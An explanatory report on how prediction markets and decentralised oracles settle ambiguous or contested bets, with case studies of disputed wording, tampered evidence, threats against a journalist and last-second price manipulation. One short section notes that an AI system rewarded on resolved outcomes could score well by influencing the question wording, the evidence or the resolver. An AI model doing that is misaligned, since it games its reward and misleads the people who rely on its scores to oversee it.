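# How prediction markets and decentralized oracles settle ambiguous or disputed outcomes, and what this implies for AI oversight

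## What has to be decided before a bet can be paid

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose value depends on a future event, such as an election, a football match, a central bank's decision or a ceasefire. Trading continues until the outcome becomes clear, and the market then pays whoever holds the winning side. Forecasters value these markets for their prices, which combine what many traders know into a single number. But a person or procedure still has to decide what happened, and the payout depends on that decision even if it is wrong.

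A market's *resolution* is the ruling on which outcome counts as having happened under its rules. The payout that follows is the *settlement*. The *resolver*, which makes the ruling, can be a company, a vote, a jury, a data feed or an AI model. Most resolutions are straightforward. For example, a team wins, the league publishes the score, and the people who bet on that team are paid. Problems arise when the rules do not fit the event, the evidence is thin, or someone with money on the losing side can influence the ruling.

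### A contract that pays one dollar or nothing

The standard contract answers a yes/no question and trades between $0 and $1. Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* gives the example of a "yes" contract that costs 40 cents, which is meant to represent a 40% chance that the event will happen. The buyer receives $1 if it happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose one trader buys 100 "yes" contracts at 40 cents and another buys the 100 matching "no" contracts at 60 cents. Together they put up $100, and the resolution determines which of them receives all of it.

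*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) explains why the price works as a probability. A trader who thinks the event is more likely than the price implies has a reason to buy, one who thinks it less likely has a reason to sell, and their trades move the price. For example, someone who puts the chance at 55% expects a contract that costs 40 cents to pay 55 cents on average. The price is only a rough estimate of the probability, since fees, thin trading and the cost of tying up money all shift it a little.

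There is a further complication, which matters more for this subject. The contract pays on the resolution and not on the event itself. Let *q* be the chance that the event happens, *a* the chance that the resolver rules "no" when it did happen, and *b* the chance that the resolver rules "yes" when it did not. Leaving fees aside, a fair price for the "yes" contract is

*q* × (1 − *a*) + (1 − *q*) × *b*

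With a perfect resolver, *a* and *b* are zero and the price is *q*. If an event has a 2% chance of happening, and traders see a 5% chance that a false "yes" would be accepted, the fair price is about 7 cents, more than three times the real probability. An unreliable resolver can therefore distort the forecast even in a market it resolves correctly.

When the resolver gets it wrong, the whole stake goes to the wrong side. In the example above, the trader who correctly bought "yes" loses $40 and the other trader collects $100. For this reason, *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that incorrect settlement is a security failure as well as an accuracy problem.

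Prediction markets handle large sums, but trading volume usually counts each contract at its $1 face value, whatever the buyer paid, so a 5-cent contract adds a full dollar. By that measure, monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two leading markets, rose from $26 billion in May 2026 to $53 billion in July (Radde, *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July*, 2026). For October, the venture firm a16z crypto counted a record $123.6 billion across prediction markets, for which traders paid $22.7 billion in cash (Basis Desk, *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume*, 2026). Open interest, the total value of positions still awaiting settlement, reached $3.1 billion. This figure is the most relevant here because it measures the money that a resolution can still move.

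Much of this trading is on outcomes that are easy to settle. Pew Research Center found that sports made up 80% of Kalshi's volume and 39% of Polymarket's between July 2024 and early May 2026. Politics, where wording and evidence cause more difficulty, accounted for 4% on Kalshi and 32% on Polymarket. A single round of elections can still attract large sums. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) put trading on the 2026 US midterms at $2.7 billion.

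### Why a blockchain program needs an oracle

A company that runs a market can pay employees to read the news and decide who won. Some markets try to do without such a company. They keep their contracts on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together, and hold traders' money in a *smart contract*, a program on that ledger that releases funds according to fixed rules.

Such a program cannot look anything up. Kota explains that every computer on the network must be able to rerun the program and get the same result, and a website could return different answers at different times. If one computer found "no deal yet" at noon and another found "deal signed" a minute later, they would disagree about who owns the money. So the answer has to come from outside, as a ledger entry that every computer reads in the same form. An *oracle* is a system that supplies such entries.

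This solves the technical problem but not the practical one, because the smart contract can check only that an answer arrived through the right procedure, not that it is true. Whoever controls the procedure can redirect the funds without breaking any code. Attackers have done this in the neighbouring field of decentralised finance, and Kota cites losses of over $400 million from 41 oracle manipulation attacks there in 2022.

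A data feed is enough to settle some questions. For example, Polymarket runs markets on whether the price of bitcoin will go up or down over a period such as an hour, and settles them from a price stream supplied by Chainlink, a network that collects data from several providers. The market resolves "up" if the average price at the end is equal to or above the average at the start, so the same price data always give the same result. But a data feed can't settle whether a government has "agreed" to something or whether a peace is "permanent". For questions like these, Polymarket's international exchange uses an *optimistic oracle*, which accepts a proposed answer unless someone challenges it within a set time.

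### Error, ambiguity and manipulation

Resolutions go wrong, or become contested, for different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The most ordinary source of disputes is honest error, where there is a right answer but the resolver or proposer has missed it. Liu and colleagues call this a "benign error" and attribute it to premature submission, technical failure and good-faith misreading of the rules. It seems to explain a good share of disputes. In their data from Polymarket and UMA, the oracle that Polymarket uses, more than half of all challenges arose because someone had proposed an answer before the specified resolution time. Disputes are rare overall, at about 1.5% of UMA proposals according to Kota. Almost any competent person could correct errors of this kind by taking a second look.

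In a truly ambiguous case, the rules give no unique right answer. In June 2026, a $345 million Polymarket contract on an Iran peace deal went into dispute (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*). The contract required a "permanent" peace, and the parties had reached an interim agreement. More facts about the agreement would not necessarily have helped, because the dispute was over what "permanent" meant, and honest, well-informed people could rule either way. A platform can respond by clarifying the rules, cancelling the question or splitting the money. Polymarket's rules include a rare 50-50 result, in which every contract pays 50 cents (Polymarket, *Resolution*). This compromise is not neutral, because a trader who bought at 90 cents loses 40 cents and one who bought at 10 cents gains 40.

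Manipulation means trying to get a chosen answer regardless of the facts. Liu and colleagues describe how an attacker can profit from it. Once the true outcome is clear, contracts on the losing side trade near zero, so the attacker can buy them cheaply and then push for a false ruling in that side's favour. At 2 cents each, $2,000 buys 100,000 contracts, which would pay $100,000 after a false ruling. A second review gives no protection if the attacker controls the reviewers. The defence has to make manipulation difficult or unprofitable.

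Liu and colleagues propose a new voting system and prove that manipulation would be unprofitable in every market it settles. But they define error and manipulation only for markets with a well-defined outcome, and the proof assumes that a correct settlement can be distinguished from an incorrect one. It therefore doesn't help when the dispute is over the meaning of a word such as "permanent".

In practice the categories can be hard to tell apart from outside. In March 2025, a Polymarket contract with about $7 million in trading volume covered whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. No qualifying agreement existed, according to Liu and colleagues, yet someone proposed "yes", someone else challenged it, and the final ruling was "yes". The false result alone does not show whether the people who voted for it misread the rules or stood to profit. Vague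 wording makes this even harder to tell, because a self-interested ruling can pass for an honest interpretation.

### From the question to the payout

Resolution runs through six stages. Polymarket's international exchange is a convenient example because its process has all of them.

1. *Question.* The platform writes down what counts as "yes", which source will decide it, when the market ends and how to treat awkward cases. The title only describes the question, and the rules govern. If something unforeseen comes up after trading has begun, Polymarket may issue a *clarification*, an official note that interprets the rules and, by its own policy, cannot change the question's fundamental intent.

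2. *Evidence.* The event happens or fails to happen, and it leaves a record: a score, a press release, a court filing, a published statistic. The resolver normally works from the record. Anyone who can alter the record, or the event, can change the result without going near the resolver.

3. *First answer.* A *proposer* names the winning outcome and posts a *bond*, typically $750, which a wrong or premature proposal forfeits.

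4. *Challenge.* For two hours, the *challenge window*, others can dispute the answer by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the answer stands.

5. *Final ruling.* A first dispute leads to a fresh proposal. A second one sends the question to a vote of people who hold UMA's token.

6. *Payout.* Trading stops, each winning contract becomes redeemable for $1 and each losing one is worth nothing.

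According to Polymarket's timetable, an undisputed market settles about two hours after the proposal, and a disputed one takes four to six days. But the software connecting Polymarket to UMA sets no limit on how long a question can stay unresolved if no usable answer emerges, according to a July 2026 audit by the security firm OpenZeppelin.

The order of the stages matters because later stages usually don't correct a fault in an earlier one. A careful jury cannot supply a definition that the question lacks, and it will reach the wrong verdict if it relies on a forged document. The final ruling is also a weak point when it is made by vote. Liu and colleagues observe that the system then treats the winning answer as correct, and a trader has no independent standard to appeal to.

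### Six systems and who rules in them

Kalshi is an American exchange supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator. Kalshi's staff check outcomes against sources they specify in advance, and a committee handles ambiguous cases.

Polymarket runs an international exchange on a blockchain and a smaller American exchange, and the CFTC regulates only the American one. According to Polymarket Guide's *Oracles*, the company's Markets Team resolves markets on the American exchange, while on the international exchange the team issues clarifications and UMA resolves the markets.

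UMA is a blockchain protocol that supplies answers to Polymarket and other programs. It uses an optimistic oracle, and token holders vote on disputed answers through the Data Verification Mechanism (DVM).

Augur, which opened on the Ethereum blockchain in 2018, was an early attempt to run a prediction market without an operator. Its disputes require progressively larger stakes and can end in a *fork*, which splits Augur's token into rival versions.

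Kleros is a blockchain court that takes disputes from other services and runs no prediction market of its own. It selects jurors at random from people who have locked up its token.

Metaculus is a forecasting site where people submit probabilities and earn scores instead of trading contracts. Its staff can annul a question, in which case no forecast on it counts.

| System | Who gives the first answer | Who rules if it is contested |
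|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Company staff | Outcome Review Committee |
| Polymarket (US) | Markets Team | Markets Team |
| Polymarket (international) | A proposer, through UMA | UMA token holders |
| UMA | A proposer with a bond | UMA token holders |
| Augur | A reporter whom the market's creator chooses | Holders of Augur's REP token |
| Kleros | Nobody; the dispute comes from another service | Random panel of jurors, with appeals |
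| Metaculus | Staff | Staff |

The division between settlement by a company and settlement by a crowd is less clear than the table suggests. Polymarket still tells its users that anyone can propose an answer, but The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* reported a restriction to approved proposers. The OpenZeppelin audit also mentions a way for a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator to resolve a market directly. A "decentralized" system may still rely on several trusted people, and it helps to identify them before examining how its voters behave.

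### When the bet is on an AI system's answer

Developers can train or judge an AI system by having it make a forecast or recommend a plan, then rewarding or scoring it once the outcome is settled. Nobody needs to know the right answer when the system responds. But the reward, like the payout on a contract, depends on how the question is resolved, which can differ from what happened. A system can do well by being right or by influencing the wording of the question, the evidence or the resolver, and nobody can tell which from the score alone. A company or a rival that wants a particular system to pass or fail could influence the resolution in the same ways.

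Kota tested how well language models resolve questions, using 1,189 Kalshi markets as the test set and Kalshi's own rulings as the answer key. If Kalshi had resolved one of those markets wrongly, even by honest mistake, a model that read the evidence correctly would have been marked wrong.

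## Writing a question that can be settled

The resolver of a market has to apply a text written before the event. If the text has a gap, the resolver fills it afterwards, when traders already know which reading would pay them. Disputes of all kinds are increasing, though so is trading. Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy’s Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026) reports more than 1,150 disputed Polymarket markets by early June, already above the total for 2025.

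Besides the source, end date and edge cases that Polymarket lists, a usable rule needs definitions of its main terms, a payout for the case where no answer fits, and a statement of whether the evidence must also appear before the cutoff or only the event must happen by then. Several of Polymarket's largest disputes arose in markets where one of these was missing or unclear.

### Defining the terms

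In February 2026, traders on Kalshi and Polymarket argued over whether the rapper Cardi B had given a "performance" at the Super Bowl, where she danced onstage. Polymarket decided that she had. Kalshi avoided the question and in effect gave refunds, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026).

The best-known dispute of this kind concerned Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, who had appeared in military-style clothing since Russia's invasion in 2022. In 2025, a Polymarket market asked whether he would wear a suit. He then attended a NATO meeting in an outfit that several news outlets called a suit, which supported a "yes" resolution. But UMA's token holders were reluctant to count it as one, and the market resolved "no", as Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* recounts. The crypto investment firm Galaxy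 puts the market's trading volume at $237 million. A year later, people in the industry still used the dispute, known as "Suitgate", as the benchmark for a large one.

The word "suit" allowed at least two tests, one based on what the garments were and the other on what the press called them. The rule could have required a jacket and trousers cut from the same cloth, though people would still have argued over photographs. Or it could have required three of five named news agencies to use the word "suit" within a week. This would have been easier to apply, but it would have left the decision to the agencies' caption writers.

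### Choosing a source

A rule that names a source should also specify whether the source is evidence of the outcome or defines the outcome. Protos describes a Polymarket market on whether the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a US cost-cutting body linked to Elon Musk, would cut $3 billion of diversity contracts before March. The rules relied on the figure at doge-tracker.com, which did show more than $3 billion, but according to Protos that figure rested on false claims by DOGE. A resolver could therefore follow the rule only by paying out on cuts that had not happened.

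One more sentence in the question would have settled the matter by stating whether the displayed figure is final even if it is wrong. If it is final, traders know how the market will settle, but anyone who can influence the website can influence the payout. If better evidence can override the figure, that risk is smaller, but there is more to dispute.

A market disputed in December 2026 was worded more carefully. Traders bet on whether bitcoin will leave wallets that belong to Satoshi Nakamoto, bitcoin's pseudonymous creator. Since nobody has established who Nakamoto is, the rule relies on labels from Arkham, a blockchain analysis company. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* explains the conditions. "Yes" requires an outflow or swap, by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on December 31, from a wallet that Arkham identifies as Nakamoto's. The transaction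 does not count if Arkham removes the label or names another entity as the source. If Arkham closes permanently, a consensus of credible sources takes its place.

As of December 6, traders had challenged two "yes" proposals, and the market was in final review without a ruling. The rule replaces an unanswerable question with one that anyone can look up, but it also lets Arkham change the result by editing a label. A rule like this therefore needs a cutoff after which edits no longer count. Otherwise Arkham could withdraw the label the day after the market paid "yes".

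### What has to happen before the cutoff

A cutoff needs a date, a time and a time zone. Midnight in New York is 8:30 a.m. in Tehran in winter, so a deadline of "by February 28" can include or exclude an Iranian event depending on which city's time applies. Even an exact cutoff doesn't help if nobody knows precisely when the event happened. One market asked whether Ayatollah Ali Khamenei would be "out" as Iran's supreme leader by February 28, 2026. Days later, traders were still arguing over the timeline of the attack and his time of death, with more than $115 million wagered and payouts on hold, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026).

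A harder problem arises when an event happens before the deadline but becomes public after it. This happened with Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, a company that holds more than 840,000 bitcoins. Polymarket ran a series of contracts on whether the company would sell any of them by various dates. Under the main terms, as quoted by Galaxy, each contract would resolve "yes" if Strategy sold any bitcoin by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on the date in its title, and "no" otherwise. The primary source was "information from MSTR and onchain data" (MSTR is Strategy's ticker), with a consensus of credible reporting as backup.

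Strategy sold 32 bitcoins for about $2.5 million between May 26 and May 31, 2026, and disclosed the sale on June 1 in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The contract for May 31 had expired the night before. Crypto Valley Journal put trading on that contract at more than $60 million, while Galaxy gives $301 million, which probably covers the whole series.

The case for "yes" was that the rule concerned a sale, which the company's own filing placed before the deadline, while the case for "no" was that nobody could have confirmed the sale by then. Someone proposed "no" before traders noticed the filing, and after a challenge the second proposal was also "no". On June 1 Polymarket added a note to the market saying that "confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify."

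The Block's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reported that a trader known as willo2 claimed to have lost $500,000, partly on large "yes" bets placed on June 1, when the market was still open. Willo2 argued that if confirmation had to arrive by May 31, trading should have stopped then. Another trader, 0xDinosaur, had paid about $35,000 for 49,696 "yes" shares, or roughly 70 cents each.

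The text favours "yes", because its only deadline applies to the sale. Still, the "no" side had a practical point, since a "no" is never quite safe if the company can reveal an old sale months later. A rule can deal with this by setting a second, later deadline for evidence, but this one did not.

UMA's voters ruled "no". The contracts for June 30 and December 31 had already resolved "yes" without a dispute, which Crypto Valley Journal takes as a sign that the dispute came from the cutoff wording and not the facts. That seems right, but the later contracts don't show which reading was correct, because the sale and its disclosure both came before those dates and either reading gave "yes".

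On July 3, two holders of "yes" shares, William Wood and Thomas Bush, filed suit in a New York state court against the two companies behind Polymarket, its chief executive, Shayne Coplan, and its chief marketing officer, Matthew Modabber. According to The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision*, the plaintiffs allege breach of contract and deceptive practices, among other claims. They argue that the note changed the question from whether Strategy had sold bitcoin to whether anyone had confirmed a sale by the deadline. They want the $1 per share that a "yes" would have paid, plus further damages.

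In 2024, Polymarket overrode a UMA ruling on whether Barron Trump had been involved in a cryptocurrency called DJT, and compensated the "yes" holders. According to Crypto Valley Journal, Polymarket can no longer do this because its contracts now bind it to the UMA vote, although the administrator override described in OpenZeppelin's audit may still allow it.

### When two clauses point in different directions

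Long, detailed rules can fail too. Accrue's *US x Iran permanent peace deal by...?* gives the rules for a market on a "permanent peace deal" between the United States and Iran. An agreement counted if it explicitly indicated that hostilities "have ended or will permanently cease", or used equivalent language. It did not count if it was explicitly temporary or lacked a definitive commitment to a lasting end to hostilities, and the rules gave an extension of that April's two-week ceasefire as an example. By the deadline, either both countries had to sign or formally adopt a written agreement, or both governments had to confirm clearly and publicly that one was in place. Reports of progress in negotiations were not enough.

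Separate contracts covered different dates. Trading across all of them eventually reached $478.91 million, including $177.37 million on the June 15 contract, according to Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling*.

Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026) reported that both countries announced an agreement on the weekend before June 15. Ynetnews quotes the two passages of this memorandum of understanding that led to the dispute. One declared "the immediate and permanent end of military operations", and the other committed the parties to negotiate and reach a final agreement within 60 days. Readers could argue from the first passage that the memorandum met the definition almost word for word, or from the second that it was an interim arrangement, which the exclusions ruled out. The rule gave no order of priority between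 the definition and the exclusions.

The June 15 contract also had a timing problem. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) cites two pieces of evidence for "yes". President Trump had posted on June 14 that the deal was "now complete", and Iran's Supreme National Security Council had confirmed that the two countries had finalised a memorandum. But the formal signing came only on June 17, and that day Trump told reporters that if he didn't like the memorandum, "we'll go back to shooting at them". Omer Aganihu, a trader who lost about $2,300, told the Israeli newspaper Calcalist that Washington never issued the official confirmation the rule required, and that Iran had backed away from its own statement before the deadline.

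By then more than 99% of the voting power in UMA's vote had gone to "yes", which became the final ruling. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт* (2026), the losing traders were preparing to go to court by July 6, and one of their complaints was that some voters had bet on the outcome.

Ynetnews cites continued attacks after the ruling as evidence that no permanent agreement existed. The attacks are weaker evidence than they seem, because the rule depended on what the agreement contained, not on whether the peace would last, which no resolver could have observed by June 15. The objections about the 60-day clause and the missing signature are stronger because they are based on the rule itself. A trader who cared about actual peace would have been better served by a different question, such as whether either country would strike the other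 in the 90 days after signing.

### Clarifications

Traders on Polymarket's international exchange can request a clarification in a Discord channel. If the company issues one, it publishes the clarification on the blockchain under the heading "Additional context", and UMA's voters are supposed to take it into account. The clarification is not a ruling, but in the Strategy case the voters chose the outcome it supported.

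A late clarification moves money because, once the facts are public, the interpretation is the only thing left to trade on. On June 1 everyone could read that Strategy had sold bitcoin. The price of "yes" then reflected the chance that voters would count the sale, and it fell below 1 cent after the dispute escalated. The shares 0xDinosaur had bought for $35,000 were then worth less than $500. The Iran contracts also stayed open during their dispute, so people could bet on how the arbitrators would rule (Chepkova, 2026, *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem*). Anyone who learns the wording of a clarification before it is published can make an almost certain profit.

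Market creators rarely clarify their questions. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) reconstructed the history of 185,550 Polymarket questions from blockchain records and found 1,549 clarifications by market creators, so fewer than 1% of the questions received one.

Most clarifications came fairly early. A dispute can send a question back to the oracle as a new request, so Nechepurenko matched each clarification to the requests it applied to. In 1,426 of the 1,711 resulting pairs (83%), the clarification came after the request opened but before anyone proposed an answer. On Polymarket's newer systems, the typical gap between request and proposal ranges from about two days to more than eight, and much of that time can pass before the event.

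This is only partly reassuring, because a clarification made before the first proposal can still come after the event, and the blockchain does not record when the answer became knowable. The Strategy note seems to have come later than most, since someone had already proposed "no". The counts also don't show how much money each clarification moved, and one late note on a large market can matter more than hundreds of early ones on small markets.

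Polymarket could limit the damage by suspending trading before it publishes a clarifying note, or by refusing to issue notes once the event has happened. But if it refuses, the voters have to decide how to fill the gap in the rule, and some of them may have money on the answer.

### Paying out when no answer fits

When a question turns out to have no right answer, the platform can split the pot evenly, let people trade "Invalid" as a third outcome, or annul the question and return the stakes. This choice affects prices from the first day of trading.

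Suppose a question has a 10% chance of proving unanswerable. If it can be answered, the chance of "yes" is 2%. Ignoring fees, the fair prices are as follows.

With a 50-50 split, "yes" pays $1 in 1.8% of cases (0.9 × 0.02) and 50 cents in 10% of cases. Its fair price is 1.8 + 5 = 6.8 cents, well above the real 2% chance. The split also gives people a reason to write flawed questions and buy the cheap side.

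Augur's second version let people trade "Invalid" as a third outcome. For example, "yes" might cost 1.8 cents, "no" 88.2 cents and "Invalid" 10 cents. Dividing the "yes" price by the sum of the "yes" and "no" prices gives a 2% chance of "yes" if the question is valid. A high "Invalid" price is also a public warning that the question may be badly written. But people who bought "yes" or "no" lose everything if the question is ruled invalid, and holders of "Invalid" have a reason to make that happen.

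With annulment, a buyer who pays *c* cents gets *c* back if the question fails. The fair price satisfies *c* = 0.1*c* + 1.8, so *c* is 2 cents, which matches the real chance. This is the best result for the forecast, but refunds are awkward once contracts have changed hands. Suppose Ann buys "yes" for 20 cents, Ben buys the matching "no" for 80, and Ann then sells to Carl for 60. Ben and Carl are owed $1.40, but the pot holds only $1. The exchange must take back Ann's profit or cover the difference. Metaculus can annul questions without this problem because its forecasters risk their scores, not deposits.

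| Method | What "yes" pays if no answer fits | Fair "yes" price in the example | Who gains if the question fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-50 split | 50 cents | 6.8 cents | Holders of the cheaper side |
| Tradeable "Invalid" | Nothing | 1.8 cents | Holders of "Invalid" |
| Annulment with refunds | The purchase price | 2 cents | Whoever was about to lose |

Annulment looks like the clear choice for a forecasting site. On an exchange, a tradeable "Invalid" outcome gives the most informative prices but makes the product more complicated. With any fallback, someone still has to decide that the question has no answer, and traders will dispute that decision too. A fallback therefore works best when the rule limits it to a few stated circumstances.

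### Rewriting the Strategy question

It is easy to repair a rule in hindsight, and language models have not been able to foresee disputes from rule text alone. But late disclosure was a predictable problem for a market about a company's private transactions. A better version might read like this:

**Will Strategy sell any bitcoin by May 31, 2026?**

- *Event.* "Yes" if Strategy or a subsidiary sells any amount of bitcoin between the opening of this market and 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on May 31, 2026. The date of the sale counts, not the date of its disclosure. Transfers between the company's own wallets and pledges of bitcoin as collateral do not count as sales.
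- *Source.* Strategy's filings with the SEC or, if there are none on the subject, its other public statements. Blockchain data can support these but cannot prove a sale without them.
- *Deadline for evidence.* 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on June 30, 2026. Nobody may propose "no" before then. Later disclosures and corrections have no effect.
- *Trading.* Ends at 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on May 31, 2026.
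- *Unclear dates.* If Strategy reports a sale over a period that runs past May 31, the market resolves "no" unless the company dates at least part of the sale to May 31 or earlier by the deadline for evidence.
- *No answer.* If Strategy's statements still contradict each other at the deadline for evidence, each contract pays 50 cents. In every other case, the market resolves "yes" or "no".

The drawback of the second deadline is that if Strategy had sold nothing, holders of "no" would have waited an extra month for their money, with no chance to sell in the meantime. Strategy did sell, so the June 1 filing would have settled the market as "yes" immediately. willo2 could not have placed the June 1 bets, because trading would have ended the night before.

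## Protecting the evidence and the event from tampering

An honest resolver who follows good rules will still reach the wrong answer if someone has altered the evidence those rules specify. A bettor can interfere with the instrument or publication that records the outcome, with the person who reports it, or with the event itself. Tampering with the event is the hardest to remedy, because the record is still accurate and the resolver is right to pay.

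Cases involving each of the three targets became public between October 2025 and April 2026. In most of these cases, the evidence of what happened is much stronger than the evidence of who did it or why.

### A map and a thermometer

In November 2025, Polymarket ran a market on whether Russia would capture a road junction in Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, by the end of November 15. The rules, which the market-data site Struct reproduces, relied on an online map from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington. Red shading on any part of the junction was enough for "yes", even if Ukraine later recaptured it.

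Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that a junction on the map turned red just before the market resolved, although Ukrainian forces were still fighting for the town. The "yes" side collected, and the red was gone by the next morning. Some bettors stood to make a profit of 33,000%, which means they had paid about 0.3 cents per contract.

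The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirms that the false edit was "unauthorized and unapproved" and was made on the night of November 15. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* links the edit to the payout because the two coincided, though it puts the edit about half a day earlier than ISW does. ISW then removed a researcher's name from its website, and one unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that the think tank had fired him. None of this proves a motive or shows that whoever made the edit held contracts or acted for someone who did.

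The rules excluded "temporary glitches or errors in the map", which should have covered a false edit. But the market paid out before ISW disowned the edit, so the exclusion didn't help. The rules also named a map from the Ukrainian project DeepState, but only as a replacement if ISW's map became unavailable.

Neither ISW nor DeepState had agreed to let bettors use its maps. Both object to it, according to the news site Meduza (2025), which counted nearly 100 open Polymarket bets on the war in mid-November, with almost $100 million at stake. Publishers protect their work against errors that matter to their readers, but an overnight error that did little harm to ISW's readers was enough to settle a bet.

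In the Paris case, the suspected target was a temperature sensor at the Charles de Gaulle Airport weather station. Polymarket used the station's readings to settle bets on the city's daily high. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the readings jumped by 4°C on the evening of April 6. On April 15, the temperature had peaked at 18.8°C and fallen to 16.9°C before rising to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. Bets on the two days' temperatures totaled about $1.4 million.

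One trader bet $119 on April 15 that the day's high would not be 18°C and made $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The price works out to roughly half a cent per contract. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area had recorded the temperature spike, and that the bet was 20 times the trader's usual size. The trader later deleted the account.

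Météo-France, the national weather service, filed a police complaint for tampering. It told the cryptocurrency news site DL News that it based the complaint on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" as well as the data. This evidence makes tampering likely, but as of these April reports, the police had not said who was responsible or whether the winning trader was involved. The popular story that someone used a hairdryer is speculation from online forums.

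Polymarket switched to a sensor at another airport, Le Bourget, on April 19, but tampering did not become much harder because the market still depended on one instrument. A daily high is also especially easy to manipulate, since a few minutes of false readings can determine it. Tampering with an airport sensor can cause harm beyond the bet, because pilots and air traffic controllers use the same readings for take-offs and landings.

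### Pressure on a reporter

On March 10, 2026, Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near the city of Beit Shemesh, injuring nobody. Polymarket had a contract on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and intercepted missiles did not count. His short report could therefore decide the bet, depending on whether it described a missile or debris from an interception.

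Fabian describes what followed in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (2026). Strangers wrote to ask for a correction, politely at first. Someone then circulated a forged email in which Fabian appeared to agree to one. An acquaintance offered a journalist at another outlet a share of the winnings if Fabian changed the report, and the journalist passed on the request. Finally, a man calling himself Haim mentioned details about Fabian's family and warned that if the report cost the bettors $900,000, they would spend at least as much "to finish you". Fabian went to the police and did not change the report.

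The threats are well documented. The Washington Post reviewed messages for *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026), and Polymarket condemned the harassment and said it had banned the accounts involved. Haim's identity and the $900,000 position are unverified. It's also not quite certain what landed. Fabian cites the size of the explosion and verbal confirmation from the Israeli military, but the military's daily report did not mention a strike.

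The incentive to threaten Fabian grew after the event. The Washington Post found that about $200,000 was at stake at the end of March 10 and traders wagered another $7 million while the outcome was in dispute. Calcalist's *I knew I had reported accurately and would not change it* later put the total at $23 million. Polymarket kept the market open, which let people take large new positions on a question that one reporter seemed able to settle.

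The forged email could not change the report, but it could persuade other traders, or the people who would rule on the dispute, that a correction was coming. Checking with the source directly would expose such a forgery, but the source would then receive even more messages about the bet.

### Making the event happen

Some markets let people bet on which words a speaker will use. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended an earnings call on October 30, 2025, by reciting "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket had bet $84,000 on which words would be said during the call, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025).

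Armstrong told his audience that he had been "tracking the prediction market", DL News reported. This shows that he knew about the bets when he said the words, but not that he had money on them. "Yes" was the correct ruling because he did say them. The weakness was in the contract, which let one person decide the outcome just by speaking.

### Five-minute bitcoin contracts

Traders can also move a market price by trading. One of Polymarket's up-or-down bitcoin contracts lasts only five minutes, and someone who holds "up" can buy bitcoin in the last few seconds to try to push the price above its starting level. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) reports signs of this on a large scale.

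The study combined Polymarket's blockchain records with trading data from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, for July 2025 to early April 2026. The contract launched on February 12, so the data cover Binance trading before and after the launch. The study divided every five-minute period into ten-second intervals and measured the imbalance between buying and selling in each. After the launch, the imbalance in the final ten seconds, relative to the rest of the period, was 50% larger than before.

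The increase was concentrated in periods where it could affect a payout. In about 6% of periods, the odds were still near even ten seconds before the end, and the final jump in those periods was about 3.9 times as large as in the others. Roughly a quarter of the last price move in those periods reversed within ten seconds, compared with a tenth in the others. A price move caused by real news would have tended to last.

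Dai and colleagues then selected the tenth of periods with the most lopsided trading in the final ten seconds (1,613 periods), without using the odds or the result. When the late trading went against a side that the market had rated at 90% or more, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods.

The study also identified 821 wallets, out of about 243,000, that made $8.2 million in the suspicious periods and roughly broke even in the rest. Retail traders lost $7.6 million. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the study labels a wallet a manipulator if it traded in at least five suspicious periods and made at least $2,000 across them. This rule guarantees that the group made money in those periods, and traders who had merely been lucky would also tend to break even elsewhere. The win rates are limited too, because a large honest order can overturn a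 result as easily as a dishonest one.

The best evidence of intent comes from a change in Polymarket's rules. Until August 6, 2026, the contract compared two single price readings. Since August 14, it has compared 60-second averages, so a price push in the final ten seconds has only a sixth of the effect. Ordinary bitcoin traders had no reason to respond to this change, yet the extra late trading in near-even periods became statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the remaining late pushes no longer overturned results.

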